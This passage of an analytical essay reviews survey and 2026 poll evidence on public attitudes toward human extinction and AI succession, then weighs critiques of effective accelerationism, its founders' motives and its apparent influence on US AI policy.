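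The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855, but the last column covers only 71. In the American sample, the effect of the sterility version was too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long term unless someone mentions it.

Most people seem to mind the end of humanity even when nobody dies. Of the British participants who read the sterility version, 83 per cent ranked no catastrophe as best and universal sterility as worst, though fewer than half thought that losing the last fertile people was worse than everything before it. Accelerationists might read the low figures in the top row as a sign that most people object to extinction mainly because it kills, and so might tolerate a peaceful succession, but the sterility rankings count against that reading.

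The study still doesn't show what people think of machine successors. In the utopia version, extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which Moravec and Danaher hope machines would preserve. On the other hand, the utopia it described was for humans. The large differences between versions also suggest that the results of a poll on succession would depend heavily on its wording. People might respond quite differently to "conscious heirs who remember us" than to "machines that take our place".

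More recently, Coleman and colleagues asked three small samples, one of 143 people in China and two of 185 and 251 in the United States, whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In each sample, between 66 and 70 per cent said bad, 6.5 to 9 per cent said good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering, which counts against Shiller's proposal that humanity should dwindle peacefully. But one of their main reasons was the loss of all human progress, and machines might be able to continue some of that.

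People consider the risk of human extinction less urgent when they compare it with other problems. When the question mentioned only extinction, 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But 251 Americans who ranked it against other social issues put it sixth out of eight, behind homelessness and law and order. The first group's answer also fits poorly with their estimates of the risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent, while the median chance they said would make it the highest priority was 30 per cent.

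### What the 2026 polls asked

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and millions of people learned that AI experts routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned.

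The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said it was developing too quickly.

The panic may have raised these numbers, but probably not by much. Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share who expected more harm, 53 per cent, had changed little since March.

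Neither poll asked about succession. The 73 per cent figure is indirect evidence that people value human survival, since they would hardly worry about losing something they didn't care about. But it doesn't show how they would judge a slow, voluntary change. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a more directly relevant finding, that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. That is hard to reconcile with AI inheriting the world, or with handoverism.

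Most Americans don't want to abandon the technology, however. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent thought companies should slow down, and 30 per cent thought they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This position is closer to Buterin's d/acc than to e/acc or a permanent ban. Majority opinion matters a great deal to the consent objection, which is about who may take the risk, even though a majority can be wrong about what future would be best.

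Only 24 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who build AI don't always do much to earn that trust. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who said that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI. He wasn't worried, because "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Lin works on safety, so this detachment isn't limited to accelerationists.

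### Who gains from the philosophy

White argues in Citation Needed that e/acc's philosophy is mostly a cover for making money. White says the movements to come out of Silicon Valley all suit people who are getting extremely rich, and asks where the former billionaires are whose new philosophy convinced them that their wealth was indefensible. White makes the same accusation against effective altruism, and reads Andreessen's futuristic language as a wish to return to a time when regulators left founders alone and the public admired them.

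Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Verdon sells hardware for AI, so both have financial interests in the technology. But an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. Hume's objection to the argument from thermodynamics, for example, would apply equally to someone with nothing to gain. Motives matter more when someone asks to be trusted. Verdon has little evidence for his forecast that markets will probably keep AI friendly, so it is sensible to consider that his company needs those markets.

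Self-interest also explains the founders' views on biology poorly. Telling customers that you have no particular allegiance to living tissue is bad marketing. The New Atlantis reports that Grimes warned the founders in 2023: "You are freaking people out." She thought they were driving people to campaign for regulation. A movement interested only in profit would have dropped the posthumanism long ago, so Verdon probably believes in it.

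*Tech Strikes Back*, Asparouhova's more favourable account in The New Atlantis, explains e/acc as a response to technology workers' loss of confidence. They had believed that everyone loved them until the public turned on their industry after the 2016 election. Some became ashamed of their work, while others looked for a reason to be proud of it. That helps explain why e/acc attracted many people who had nothing to do with AI. Asparouhova also argues that effective accelerationists want more people to take part in deciding how to develop new technologies, and that they want concrete plans instead of vague optimism.

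Both accounts can be true, since people often enjoy holding beliefs that also make them money. Asparouhova's account better explains the young engineers who joined early, while White's fits Andreessen better. Inviting people to build things doesn't fully answer the consent objection, because most of those at risk will never build any AI.

Self-interest doesn't reliably produce accelerationism either. The heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026, although they would profit from speed. Asparouhova notes the suspicion that such companies want regulation to win favour with the government, so each side can accuse the other of greed. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests a motive other than money. The thought that AI may destroy everything is painful, and an ideology that makes replacement seem heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. That may well be why some people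 find successionism attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, by the former technology executive Mike Brock, makes the harsher accusation that e/acc is a fascist disposition made to look futuristic. Brock argues that it glorifies speed and power, dismisses public concerns, and treats a few visionaries as entitled to decide for everyone. "Fascist" is the wrong word, because fascists wanted an all-powerful state, while Verdon strongly distrusts central control and Andreessen's manifesto lists authoritarianism and central planning among its enemies.

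Brock's argument about inevitability is stronger. If leaders persuade the public that technology follows a fixed path, voters lose their say even if elections continue. A movement can oppose strong government and still leave most people with no influence over their future, especially if a handful of companies make the decisions.

### Influence in Washington

E/acc has had sympathisers close to power. Andreessen switched his support to the Republicans, which Mind Matters (2026) attributes to the Democratic government's attempts to dictate terms to Silicon Valley. The New Atlantis named the investor and former official Jim O'Neill among the technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught. He became deputy health secretary in 2025.

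American policy also moved in the direction e/acc wanted. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and replaced it with one about removing barriers to American leadership. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Verdon credits his movement of optimists with helping to change AI policy.

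This is weak evidence that e/acc caused anything. Investors and technology companies had plenty of other reasons to oppose Biden's rules, and the Republican Party had already promised in its 2024 platform to repeal his order. The movement may have made it more respectable for engineers to oppose regulation in public, but that is hard to measure. Showing influence would require finding a decision that officials would have made differently without e/acc.

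The founders' view of biological humans is even harder to find in American policy. Trump's order gave "human flourishing" as one of its aims, along with economic competitiveness and national security. Vance said in Paris that AI "will never replace human beings", by which he mainly meant workers. When AI leaders asked for a slowdown in 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage, a concern about which humans will be ahead. There is no public evidence that the administration shares Verdon's indifference, though the polls would give it good reason to keep quiet if it did.
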